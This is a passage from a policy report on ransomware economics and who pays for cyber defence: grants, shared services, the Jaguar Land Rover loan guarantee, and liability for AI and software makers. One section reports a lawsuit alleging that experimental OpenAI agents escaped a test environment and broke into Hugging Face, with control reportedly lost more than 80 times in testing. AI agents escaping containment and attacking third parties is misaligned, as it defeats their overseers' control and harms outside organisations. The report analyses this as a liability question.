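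American sources differ even more widely. Losses in ransomware complaints to the FBI total $32.3 million, or about $9,000 per complaint. The FBI calls its figure artificially low because it normally excludes lost business, wages, equipment and outside help, and some victims report no loss at all. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 organisations in 17 countries attacked in the previous year, found an average recovery cost of $1.7 million and a median of $375,000, excluding any ransom. Sophos sells security products, and its sample covers only organisations with 100 to 5,000 employees, so its figures are a poor guide to the costs for a plumber or a village school. For US hospitals, Kweon and colleagues cite an average of $2.57 million in 2024, also excluding the ransom.

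Attackers demand less money from smaller organisations, but the demands are a larger share of revenue. In the Sophos survey, the median demand to organisations with revenue below $50 million was $140,000, or at least 0.28% of annual revenue. For organisations with revenue above $5 billion, the median demand was $5.7 million, or at most 0.11%. Fewer than half of UK businesses report having any insurance against such losses.

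Among organisations whose data the attackers had encrypted, local and state governments paid the ransom most often, at 72%, compared with 48% overall and 32% of retailers. Sophos suggests that public bodies are under pressure to restore services quickly. The survey's 1,214 victims are spread across 14 sectors, so the rate for any one sector is uncertain. But if these governments do pay this often, they are attractive targets even when they have little money to spare.

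### The security poverty line

Wendy Nather, a security analyst, coined the term "security poverty line" in the early 2010s for the level of resources below which an organisation can't protect itself effectively. These resources include money, skilled staff and the bargaining power to make a supplier fix a flaw.

If such a line exists, protection should drop sharply below some size, and organisations below it should do worse when attacked. The UK survey covers security practices rather than budgets, so it can test this only indirectly. It shows protection rising fairly steadily with size. About 12% of micro businesses review the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 22% of small, 30% of medium and 48% of large ones. The share with a formal incident response plan rises from 21% of micro businesses to 57% of medium and 76% of large ones.

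In Sophos's data, the share of attacks stopped before any encryption or extortion rises slightly more steadily with size. Victims with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34%, the next three size groups stopped between 40% and 43%, and the largest stopped 46%. In the smallest group, 43% of victims said that having too few security staff had contributed to the attack, compared with 29% to 35% in the middle groups and 40% in the largest. Larger organisations therefore don't reliably avoid staff shortages.

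Money is part of the problem. One small health and social care business told the UK survey's interviewers that it couldn't simply find £18,000 for new computer systems. But many businesses also go without cheap protections. Two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, is often free, though it takes some time and can be inconvenient. Only 43% of micro businesses require it. Some may not know how to set it up. Others may not care, since 30% of micro businesses, but no large ones, said security was a low priority for their senior managers. Because the median loss is £0, giving security a low priority may be reasonable for the owner, though not necessarily for the firm's customers.

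Schools don't fit the idea of a poverty line well. They have tight budgets, yet 14% of primary schools had acted on all ten steps in the government's basic security guidance, compared with 3% of businesses. Further education colleges reached 33%, slightly above large businesses at 30%, although the survey included only 33 colleges. Schools mostly take advice from outside consultants, while colleges and universities rely on Jisc, a not-for-profit company that provides digital services to the whole sector. Organisations with little money can apparently reach a fair standard when they have access to outside expertise. However, the survey records whether institutions took these steps, not how well the steps work. Universities did best, with 45% covering every step, yet 98% of all universities reported a breach or attack.

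### How individual victims decide whether to pay

Most evidence on ransom payments comes from organisations, but Voce and Morgan (2026), of the Australian Institute of Criminology, looked mainly at individuals in *Victim decision-making during ransomware attacks*. They used a larger survey of Australian internet users to recruit 33 people who had experienced ransomware in the previous year, and a moderator questioned them in writing online. In 20 of the 33 cases, the attack was unrelated to work.

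The attackers usually demanded several hundred dollars and set a deadline of between 48 hours and seven days. Many tried to frighten their victims with red lettering, skulls or one of the victim's passwords, and some told them not to contact the authorities. Victims often panicked at first, then looked for evidence that they had actually been hacked. Some recognised an old password and concluded that it came from a breach at another company, so the threat was probably empty. One suspected his health insurer. In cases like these, criminals use data exposed by a company's weak security to threaten its customers, who can't improve that security themselves.

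Only one of the 33 victims said they had paid. That person had lost access to work files and paid against a friend's advice. The others mostly refused because they didn't trust the attacker to restore their files. Some feared that paying would mark them as a target, and some objected on principle to funding attacks on other people. Many also had backups or could live with losing some files. One man said he would have paid if he could. He convinced the attacker that he had no money, possibly because the attacker could see the $15 in his bank account, and got his computer back without paying.

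Most victims asked someone they knew for help, often a friend, a colleague or an adult child who worked in IT. Few went to the police. Several asked nobody, because they blamed themselves or didn't know whom to ask. A helpline could give these victims the advice others got from a knowledgeable relative, which makes advice during an attack one of the cheaper ways to reduce payments.

The rate of one payer in 33 is unreliable because the sample was small, people who had paid may have been reluctant to say so, and the interviews probably took place around 2023, before the recent AI-driven attacks. If, for illustration, one extorted victim in 33 paid $500, the attacker would collect about $15 per victim. Even the cheapest attacks in the earlier example, at $35 per success, would lose money on such victims unless the attacker could also sell their data. Organisations are far more lucrative. Sophos's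 figures imply that about 27% of all organisations attacked paid, and the median payment was $769,000.

### Whether attackers are moving to smaller victims

Under the profit condition, cheaper attacks should make small victims worth attacking. But they don't make large victims less profitable, so attackers may add small targets without abandoning large ones. The cyberattack on Jaguar Land Rover in September 2025 reportedly cost the carmaker £1.9 billion, according to RUSI's *Rebooting the UK's Cyber Strategy*.

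FBI data for 2025 are consistent with ransomware spreading to smaller victims in the United States. More than 1,400 of that year's ransomware complaints, almost 40%, came from outside the critical infrastructure sectors. Legal services made up 18% of these and contractors, such as electricians, another 17%, and many firms in these trades are small. But the FBI sorts the complaints by industry rather than size, and one year of data can't show a trend.

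Attackers seem to be demanding less from organisations of similar size. Sophos found that the median ransom demand fell from $2 million in its 2024 report to $698,000 in its 2026 report. A shift towards smaller victims is unlikely to explain the fall, because Sophos kept the mix of organisation sizes in its survey roughly constant.

The UK survey suggests the opposite. The share of micro businesses that reported ransomware fell from 3% in 2023/24 to 1% in 2025/26, and large businesses remain much more likely to report it. Among charities, however, the share that suffered a ransomware crime, meaning an attack with a ransom demand, rose from less than 0.5% to 1% in a year.

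These changes rest on very few cases. One per cent of the businesses surveyed is about 21 firms, so a handful of different answers could change the trend. Tech Monitor reported that the previous year's survey showed ransomware crime against businesses rising from less than 0.5% to 1%. The figures would also miss small firms that failed to notice an attack or closed because of one.

A bigger problem is that all these data predate the rise in AI-assisted attacks that Britain's NCSC observed from September 2026. The UK interviews and the FBI's figures end in December 2025, and Sophos finished collecting answers in March 2026. If the next UK survey keeps to its usual autumn schedule, it will be the first in the series to cover the rise. A shift of attacks towards small organisations is still a forecast, so for now the case for helping them rests on their weaker defences and on the larger share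 of income that attackers demand from them.

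## Paying with public money: grants, shared services and rescues

Governments pay for protection against extortion in four ways. They give grants to exposed organisations, run free security services for anyone eligible, send specialists after an attack, and occasionally lend money or guarantee loans to keep a victim in business. Taxpayers fund most of this, which prevents free riding. Public money can also reach organisations that serve many people on a small budget. But legislatures may stop providing it, and it achieves little if an organisation has nobody to apply for it or to use what it buys.

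### Grants in the United States

In 2021 Congress created the State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program, worth $1 billion over four years. Each state had to write a cybersecurity plan and direct at least 80% of its money to local services. The Census Bureau counts about 90,000 local governments, including school districts and water boards, so the local share averaged roughly $2,200 a year for each. That might pay for some security software in a small town, but not for staff to run it.

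Recipients also had to pay part of a project's cost, and for most applicants that share rose from 10% in the first year to 40% in the fourth. The increase was meant to wean recipients off federal funding gradually, according to the trade publication GovTech, but a town that struggled to pay 10% was unlikely to manage 40%. State and local officials also said that four years was too short and that small communities had few people to spare for an application. In the first year, Connecticut could meet only half the requests it received.

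The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found a similar obstacle across federal cybersecurity grants. It warned that smaller governments are likely to lack staff who know how to apply, according to GCN's *These federal grants could help shore up your cyberdefences* (2023). A state can get round this by buying a service, such as network monitoring, for towns that agree to take it in place of cash. One state contract can replace hundreds of applications and can include staff. Many states have adopted "whole-of-state" strategies that extend support in this way, according to SC Media's *State and local governments request $300 million for cybersecurity grants* (2026).

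The public case for the programme rests on better preparation rather than a measured fall in attacks. The two federal agencies that ran it said it had made governments more prepared, and every state but one had submitted a long-term plan, according to Route Fifty's *As cyber grant program hits the halfway mark, feds laud states’ progress* (2024). A stronger test would compare attacks and recovery costs in towns that received help with those in similar towns that applied but did not receive it. Connecticut's unmet requests could have made this comparison possible.

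The programme's legal authority has lapsed twice, first on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it in November until 30 January 2026 but provided no money for new grants, according to StateTech (2025). MeriTalk reported a second lapse at the end of January, and Morris, in *Congress Extends Expired Cyber Laws in New Government Spending Deal*, then reported an extension to 30 September 2026.

The House advanced a bill in 2025 to fund the programme through 2033, but it stalled in the Senate, according to Quinlan's *Restoring State and Local Cybersecurity Grant Program tops NASCIO’s congressional priorities* (2026). In June 2026, associations of state and local governments asked the Senate for $300 million for one year, above the original average of $250 million. Officials from Florida, New York and Tennessee told a House committee that ransomware and AI-powered attacks were overwhelming many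 states' resources, White reported in *US states urge Congress to renew cybersecurity grants*. Technology leaders from those states were still pressing for renewal in early November, according to StateTech's *States to Congress* (2026).

When a grant programme gets only short extensions and may expire in a few months, a county can still buy equipment with a one-off grant, but it can't sensibly hire an analyst or sign a three-year monitoring contract.

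Schools and libraries have a separate source of money. In 2024 the Federal Communications Commission set aside $200 million over three years for their cybersecurity. The money comes from a fund that telecommunications companies pay into, and they usually recover their payments through customers' bills. The commission received 2,734 applications asking for $3.7 billion, so the budget covered about 5% of the amount requested. It chose 707 participants, who have to pay part of the cost themselves.

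Cybersecurity at rural hospitals has to compete with other needs for public money. In 2025 Congress created the Rural Health Transformation Program, a five-year, $50 billion fund that states may spend on cybersecurity, but also on recruiting staff, new equipment and other ways to improve care. Security could easily lose out, because the benefits of a better backup system may never be visible, while those of a new doctor are visible within weeks. President Biden's earlier budget proposal for 2025 would have avoided this competition by reserving $800 million for security at about 2,000 hospitals with few resources, or about $400,000 each, but Congress did not enact it.

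### British money for small firms

On 3 December 2026 the UK government announced £90 million for small and medium-sized businesses alongside its plan to ban ransom payments by public bodies and critical infrastructure. The money will give organisations access to expert NCSC services, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026). This is almost certainly the same £90 million that the government announced on 22 April for much the same purpose, to be spread over three years and delivered through existing schemes. In May, DSIT (2026) said the money would also support priority sectors such as NHS suppliers.

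There were about 5.7 million small and medium-sized businesses in 2025, according to official estimates, and about 1.4 million of them had employees. The government does not plan to divide the £90 million equally, but an equal share would be about £16 per business over three years, or £5 a year. Limiting the money to employers would raise the share to about £64, or £21 a year. Neither amount would cover the £18,000 that the care business needed for new computers.

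However, the programme could be worth its cost without protecting every firm. The government estimates that a significant attack costs £195,000 on average, so spending £30 million a year would pay for itself by preventing about 154 such attacks. That is about one in 490 of the roughly 75,000 significant attacks a year that the same estimates imply across the country. The programme would probably need to prevent more than that, because attacks on small firms tend to cost less than average.

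One main use of the public money is Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for firms with basic protections such as firewalls, prompt software updates and limits on who can use administrator accounts. In November 2026 the government cut its price by 75% for smaller firms, to between £80 and £125 plus tax, according to DCMS's *New Government-backed cyber security protections could save UK businesses thousands* (2026). The discount applies to a firm's first certificate.

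These prices imply a subsidy of £240 to £375 per certificate. *UK SMEs offered 75% discount on Cyber Essentials certification* (Chapman, 2026) reports that the discount has a budget of £2.4 million, enough for 6,400 to 10,000 certificates. That would cover less than 1% of small employers. Firms were already obtaining more than 10,000 certificates a quarter by April, according to SC Media UK's *UK pledges £90M for SME cyber resilience*. Many of those were renewals, but the discount will add little protection if it goes mainly to newcomers who would have paid full price anyway.

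A second subsidy is better aimed because it puts money into the least secure parts of a supply chain. More than 230 businesses have signed the Cyber Resilience Pledge, which commits them to require Cyber Essentials across their supply chains. On its own, that requirement pushes the cost of a large company's security onto its small suppliers. But signatories can nominate suppliers for free certification, and some suppliers also get a free adviser. A grant of up to £7 million pays for this, according to EconoTimes' *UK Offers Eligible Smaller Businesses 75% Off Cyber Essentials* (2026).

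The adviser may matter more than the discount, because a lower price doesn't help a firm that can't tell which settings to change. Consultants interviewed for SC Media UK's *Cyber Resilience Pledge* said that small firms often know security is important but don't know where to start, and that many have no security staff.

In a speech urging companies to sign the pledge, the cyber security minister, Baroness Lloyd, said that Cyber Essentials was "proven" to make successful attacks much less likely. Ministers have often cited a finding that organisations with its controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. That figure likely exaggerates the certificate's effect, because firms that seek a certificate and buy insurance are probably more careful to begin with. Offering the discount to a random selection of firms and comparing their later losses with those of the rest would give a much better estimate.

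### Services that governments run for everyone

A central service can help organisations that would never manage a grant. Until 2025 the main American example was the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which the non-profit Center for Internet Security runs. It warned members about current attacks, monitored some of their networks and blocked connections to known malicious websites. According to Quinlan, 18,000 organisations used it for free, including public hospitals, utilities, schools and police forces.

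The federal government cut part of the centre's funding in March 2025 and let its funding agreement end that September. The centre then began charging for membership. A fee is a poor fit for this kind of service because it cuts off towns that can't pay, even though warning one more town costs almost nothing. The other members may suffer too, because the centre no longer sees attacks on those towns' networks.

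Senator Mark Warner of Virginia introduced a bill to restore the funding, according to GovTech's *Senate Bill Would Restore Federal Funding for MS-ISAC* (2026). The bill would provide $50 million a year, about $2,800 for each of the 18,000 organisations. That is slightly more than the average local government received from the grant programme, but the money would pay for a working service with its own analysts.

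Britain is putting more money into central services. The £154 million package in its October 2026 Budget mainly funds new capabilities at or around the NCSC.

| Item | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70 million | Find and track software weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy |
| Cyber Shield | £60 million | Use AI agents to detect attacks and fix weaknesses |
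| Public-sector defences | £24 million | Protect public services with advanced AI |

The NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes Cyber Shield as a programme for "agentic detection, analysis and response". *UK's long-awaited National Cyber Action Plan delayed again* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI agents would look for weaknesses in government and critical infrastructure networks and repair them. The £60 million pays for the first phase and includes a £25 million fund for British AI and security companies. A separate £40 million, the only item aimed at threats that no criminal ordered, will create a unit to deal with AI agents that act without anyone's control.

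If Cyber Shield works, it could remove two common obstacles, since its agents would repair weaknesses without local staff and cost little to run on one more network. But its first users will be government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure. A small manufacturer may benefit only if the NCSC's new vulnerability centre warns it about a weakness and someone there acts on the warning.

The National Cyber Action Plan, which should set out how these programmes fit together, was due by the end of 2025. The government postponed it in July 2026 and again in November, and had not published it by 5 December. According to Martin, officials were aiming for 9 December.

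One of the NCSC's older programmes, Active Cyber Defence, does have published results. Among other things, it asks hosting companies to take down fraudulent websites. In its first-year review, the NCSC reported that Britain's share of the world's visible phishing sites fell from 5.1% in June 2016 to 3.3% in November 2017. Sites that impersonated the British government stayed online for a median of 10 hours in 2017, down from 42 hours in 2016. Faster removal leaves criminals less time to collect passwords, so these are better measures than the number of plans written. But they don't show how many people in Britain lost money, and some criminals may have moved their sites abroad.

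Warnings can also stop a ransomware attack after intruders break in but before they encrypt files. In 2023 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent organisations more than 1,200 such warnings, often after tips from security researchers. The warnings are cheap, but they depend on the attacker taking some time between breaking in and encrypting. One group in the FBI's December 2026 warning gained privileged access in under three hours, which leaves little time to reach a school with no one on duty.

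### No More Ransom

No More Ransom is a website that offers free decryption tools. The Dutch police, Europol and the security companies Kaspersky and Intel Security started it in 2016, and many other police forces and companies have since joined. A victim uploads a ransom note or an encrypted file, and the site checks whether a tool exists for that strain of ransomware. Public bodies and private firms share the cost, and security companies develop many of the tools at their own expense.

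Almost all of that cost comes before the first download. A tool that costs €200,000 to develop works out at €2,000 per user if 100 people use it, but €2 if 100,000 do. Charging for it would save little money and would lead some victims to pay the attacker instead.

In July 2021, Europol said the site's tools had helped more than six million people and kept almost €1 billion from criminals. A year later, it said the tools had helped more than 1.5 million people decrypt their devices. The total can't have fallen, so Europol probably changed what it counted, perhaps from downloads to successful decryptions.

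The €1 billion also seems to assume that everyone helped would otherwise have paid. If only one in 33 would have paid, as in the small Australian study of mostly individual victims, criminals lost about €30 million. Victims who would not have paid still benefited from recovering their files, but helping them did not make attacks less profitable.

Publishing a decryption tool can alert criminals to the flaw in their ransomware that made the tool possible. In January 2021 the security company Bitdefender released a free tool for ransomware made by the DarkSide group, which promptly fixed the flaw. That May, the group attacked Colonial Pipeline, which supplied much of the fuel on the US East Coast, and received a ransom of about $4.4 million. Giving a tool privately to known victims keeps the flaw secret for longer but doesn't reach victims who haven't reported an attack.

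No More Ransom will also help with a shrinking part of the problem as more attackers rely on threats to publish stolen data.

### Response teams

A response team can make a victim less likely to pay a ransom by restoring systems faster, though it usually arrives too late to prevent the break-in. Few small organisations could justify keeping response specialists on staff for an attack that may never come. Sharing a team makes more sense, provided the organisations don't all need it at once.

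In August 2019 attackers infected 22 local governments in Texas through a single intrusion at a shared IT supplier, and demanded $2.5 million in total. State and federal teams helped restore the governments' systems, and the state said it knew of no ransom payment. Because the infections had a common source, the state could deal with them as a single incident.

The European Union has a larger pool, the EU Cybersecurity Reserve, made up of private incident-response companies that it hires in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created the reserve. National authorities can request its help only for serious incidents at organisations in critical sectors such as health, energy and transport, so a small business such as a bakery can't use it.

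ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received €36 million in 2025 to run the reserve for three years. That is €12 million a year, or about €440,000 for each of the 27 member states. The EU can use any responder time it has paid for but not needed on preparation, such as testing hospitals' defences. This reduces waste in quiet years but doesn't increase the reserve's capacity to respond to large attacks. An attack like the one that led to breaches at some 2,200 Japanese companies in November 2026 could exhaust it within days.

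Britain plans to help smaller victims too. According to the Cabinet Office, small and medium-sized businesses that report ransomware to the police can receive support from specialist officers. This gives firms a reason to report attacks.

But if it succeeds, the officers may struggle to keep up. Just over 300 businesses voluntarily reported ransomware in the past year. The government's survey found ransomware at about 1% of businesses, or around 14,000 employers. The survey includes failed attacks and the estimate is rough, but if even a quarter of those businesses came forward, reports would rise more than tenfold.

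### The rescue of Jaguar Land Rover

A cyberattack stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) for about five weeks from the start of September 2025. JLR employed about 34,000 people in Britain, and its supply chain supported about 120,000 more jobs. Many suppliers were small firms that had no other large customer and could not last long without orders.

In late September the government agreed to guarantee a £1.5 billion loan to JLR from a commercial bank, which the company would repay over five years. It used an existing scheme for exporters, run by the state's export credit agency, UK Export Finance. Under a guarantee, the government pays the lender only if the borrower defaults. The scheme normally covers up to 80% of a loan. On that basis, if JLR had a 2% chance of defaulting and the lender recovered nothing, the expected cost to taxpayers would be

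£1.5 billion × 0.8 × 0.02 = £24 million

The fee UK Export Finance charges would offset some or all of this. The government therefore took on a large risk, but the expected cost was probably small.

The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit body that grades major cyber incidents, estimated the damage at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. This estimate covers more than 5,000 British organisations, including suppliers and dealers, though news reports sometimes give it as JLR's own loss. JLR reported £196 million in direct costs from the attack for the quarter to September, on top of its lost sales.

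Critics objected that the rescue created moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. JLR reportedly had no cyber insurance when it was attacked. If large employers expect the government to step in, they have less reason to buy insurance or to spend on backups and spare systems. That expectation also favours large companies, since the much smaller haulier KNP got no comparable rescue. And because a ransom can't exceed what the victim can afford, attackers might demand more from companies they expect the state to support.

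Supporters of the guarantee can reply that it left JLR's owners with most of the loss. The company had to repay the whole loan with interest and got no compensation for lost production. A guaranteed loan does much less than a grant to weaken a company's incentive to insure. The suppliers had no say in JLR's security, so letting them fail would have punished the wrong people. A company that can borrow may also find it easier to refuse a ransom.

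The reply is persuasive about JLR's owners but less so about its suppliers. The loan went to JLR, so suppliers depended on it to pass the benefit on. JLR began paying some of them in advance in October, more than a month after production stopped. Lending directly to suppliers would have protected them without helping the company whose defences had failed, but the government would have had to assess hundreds of small firms in a few weeks.

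One rescue can't show whether other companies have since bought less insurance. The government could limit that risk by announcing in advance that only companies with adequate insurance and tested backups would qualify for a guarantee, and that others would pay a much higher fee. Conditions imposed after an attack can't change how the victim prepared. Advance conditions work only if companies believe them, and a government facing the loss of 120,000 jobs would find it hard to turn away an employer that had ignored them.

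## Charging AI developers, software makers and banks

Taxpayers who guarantee a hacked carmaker's loan have no influence over its security, or over the software and payment services that criminals exploit. Governments could instead charge the companies that make that software or run those services. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the classic argument for this in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He proposed that an accident's cost should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it at the lowest cost.

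Suppose a flaw in an accounting program would let criminals into the computers of 10,000 small firms. The maker could fix it for $20,000, or else each firm would have to spend $50 on a workaround, for a total of $500,000. The maker will spend the $20,000 if it has to bear the losses from break-ins, but it has little reason to if the firms bear them.

### Who can prevent extortion most cheaply

Software makers fit the principle best, because one fix can protect every user who installs it.

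AI developers fit it less well. Anthropic could see that one criminal was using Claude Code against 17 organisations, which no single victim could have seen, and it stopped him by banning his accounts. But a developer can see only what happens on its own servers. If a banned attacker carries on with a downloaded model, the ban has raised his costs without preventing the harm.

Banks and cryptocurrency exchanges can delay a suspicious payment or refuse to turn a ransom into cash, though they can't stop an intrusion. Victims can sometimes prevent an attack at the lowest cost, since two-factor authentication is often free. An attack has to succeed at several stages, and the party that can stop it at the lowest cost may differ from stage to stage. Charging one party for everything would weaken the others' incentives to prevent attacks.

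A charge also has to reach the right party reliably. Suppose account checks would cost an AI developer $2 million a year and prevent 100 extortions that cost victims $50,000 each. The checks would save victims $5 million, for a net saving to society of $3 million. But if the developer skipped the checks and victims could prove the model's role in only 30 of the 100 cases, it would expect to pay $1.5 million in damages, $500,000 less than the checks would cost.

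### What AI developers give voluntarily

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to let defenders use its Claude Mythos Preview model to find flaws in important software. It considered the model too dangerous to release publicly. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations got access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, which is code that anyone may use and modify.

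According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million of the donations went to two open-source security projects, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. Apache said its share would help pay for build systems and security processes, among other things. Maintainers of widely used packages can also apply for six months of free access to one of Anthropic's paid plans.

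The partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, according to Anthropic's figure in The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check how many of these flaws the partners have fixed, because companies often repair their own code without announcing it.

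In April 2026 OpenAI offered $10 million in credits to groups working on software security and critical infrastructure, according to Tarre's *OpenAI launches Trusted Access for Cyber with major names* (2026). The first recipients included the software security companies Socket and Semgrep. In September OpenAI announced $1 billion in subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and tools in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). It aims to have defenders use the full amount within six months, and gives priority to water and electricity operators, state and local governments, smaller banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers.

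This programme comes closer than Glasswing to reaching the organisations that can't afford protection. It includes training and a pilot with MS-ISAC, the American warning service that lost its federal funding in 2025. But subsidised access isn't necessarily free, and OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* says that applying guarantees neither funding nor access. A credit also costs the developer less than its face value if providing the computing costs less than the list price, and the recipient may become a paying customer. If OpenAI doesn't renew the offer, a water company that depends on the tools will have to pay for them itself.

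### Who pays for the repair

Only Glasswing's open-source work has a detailed public record. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

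The security company VulnCheck counted fewer fixes. Its researcher Patrick Garrity found 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) in Infosecurity Magazine. About 4% of the flaws were therefore marked as fixed.

*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the two counts differ because Anthropic's 629 includes every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to the report. It also notes that VulnCheck sells data on software flaws. Anthropic's number is probably the better measure of repairs, but it is still only 12% of the flaws reported.

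Recent reporting explains only part of the delay. The industry usually allows 90 days for a repair, and Anthropic reported many of the flaws recently, but the ledger already had 2,736 public entries on 8 September, including 202 marked as fixed. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 15 more by 2 November.

The main shortage is people to check and repair the code. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), a May update, Anthropic reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow its reports because they needed more time to design fixes. Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then. Business customers used another Claude model to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the difference to businesses repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

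In October Anthropic introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that speeds up reporting by sending reports to open-source maintainers without human review, leaving them to do the checking. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says Anthropic did this because it had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the first 34 he examined, 19 weren't security flaws, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict. Anthropic says it built the scanner for projects that can already keep up with reports of serious flaws, which excludes many of the projects that most need help.

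If checking and repairing each of the 4,866 outstanding reports took two days of a developer's time at $800 a day, the work would cost about $7.8 million. That is nearly twice what Anthropic donated, but only 8% of the value of the credits it offered. A programme that paid for repair as well as discovery therefore need not cost much more than one that paid for discovery alone.

OpenAI's work on PHP, a programming language behind many websites, shows what a more complete effort involves. The security company Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, PHP's maintainers then led the repair over about two months, while OpenAI, Cloudflare and others contributed research and prepared protections before the flaw became public. That much coordination is practical for a critical flaw in a major language, but not for thousands of ordinary flaws.

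### Making software companies liable

European law makes companies that sell software pay more of the cost of fixing its flaws. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must not sell products with known exploitable flaws, and must provide security updates for as long as people can expect to use the product, normally at least five years. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw. Most other duties start on 11 December 2027.

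A manufacturer that breaks the main rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €250 million.

The act exempts volunteers who develop open-source software non-commercially, but not companies that build products from their code. A company that finds a flaw in an open-source component it uses must deal with the flaw in its own product, tell the maintainer and share any fix it has written. This follows the cheapest-preventer principle fairly well, because a company that earns money from a component can usually afford to repair it. But fines under the act go to governments rather than victims.

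Compensation comes under a separate law, the revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant has to prove three things:

- the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect
- the claimant suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers
- the defect caused that damage

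The claimant doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The court presumes the product was defective if it didn't meet a safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if the manufacturer withheld evidence that a court ordered it to disclose. A manufacturer can't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw, but a court may award less to someone who carelessly failed to install an update.

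The directive will help few victims of extortion, because only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data. Redcar council and the haulier KNP, as organisations, could not have used it. An individual could not recover a ransom either, because that is a purely financial loss. A psychotherapy patient who developed a diagnosed illness because their records were stolen might have a claim, but only if a defective product had exposed the files, rather than the clinic's careless settings.

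### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes an attack by hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and calls it "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it.

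In its complaint, California alleges that OpenAI officials told the state the company had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had since strengthened its safeguards and published technical and independent reports (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

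Bonta relies on two state laws. Under the first, he has to prove that OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive, but not that anyone lost money. The penalty is up to $2,500 per violation, so OpenAI would pay at most $200,000 for 80 incidents if the court counted each as one violation. The total could be far higher if the court counted a violation for every customer OpenAI misled.

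Under the second law, Bonta has to show that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights that the whole community shares. Courts can order a company to pay for removing a nuisance. In a California case, three companies that had sold lead paint agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million, mainly to make homes safe. A similar settlement with OpenAI could fund shared cyber defences, although lead paint in known houses is easier to define and remove than a risk from future AI models.

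The case suits the cheapest-preventer principle unusually well. OpenAI controlled the models, the test environment and the records, and no criminal intervened between the company's actions and the damage. A ransomware victim would find it much harder to win a negligence claim against an AI developer. The victim would first need to find out which model the attacker had used. The victims in Anthropic's 2025 extortion case might never have learned that Claude Code was involved if the company had not investigated. The victim would then have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care and caused their loss by breaching it. The developer could argue that the attacker would otherwise have used a different model.

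Liability is even harder to apply to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. After release, the developer can't see how people use the model, ban an abusive user or recall the copies, and users can train the safeguards away. If the developer is abroad, as DeepSeek is in China, an American court can award damages but may have no assets to seize. EU law can hold an importer responsible for a foreign manufacturer's product, but there may be no importer when someone downloads a free model from a website.

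### The UK's levy on regulated firms

A levy avoids these problems of proof because a company pays whether or not anyone can link it to a particular crime. Britain introduced the Economic Crime Levy in 2022 to help pay for action against money laundering. Banks, casinos, law firms and other businesses that have to check their customers under money-laundering rules pay according to their UK revenue. These were the rates for 2024/25:

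| Annual UK revenue | Annual charge |
|---|---|
| Under £10.2 million | Nothing |
| £10.2 million to £36 million | £10,000 |
| £36 million to £1 billion | £36,000 |
| Over £1 billion | £500,000 |

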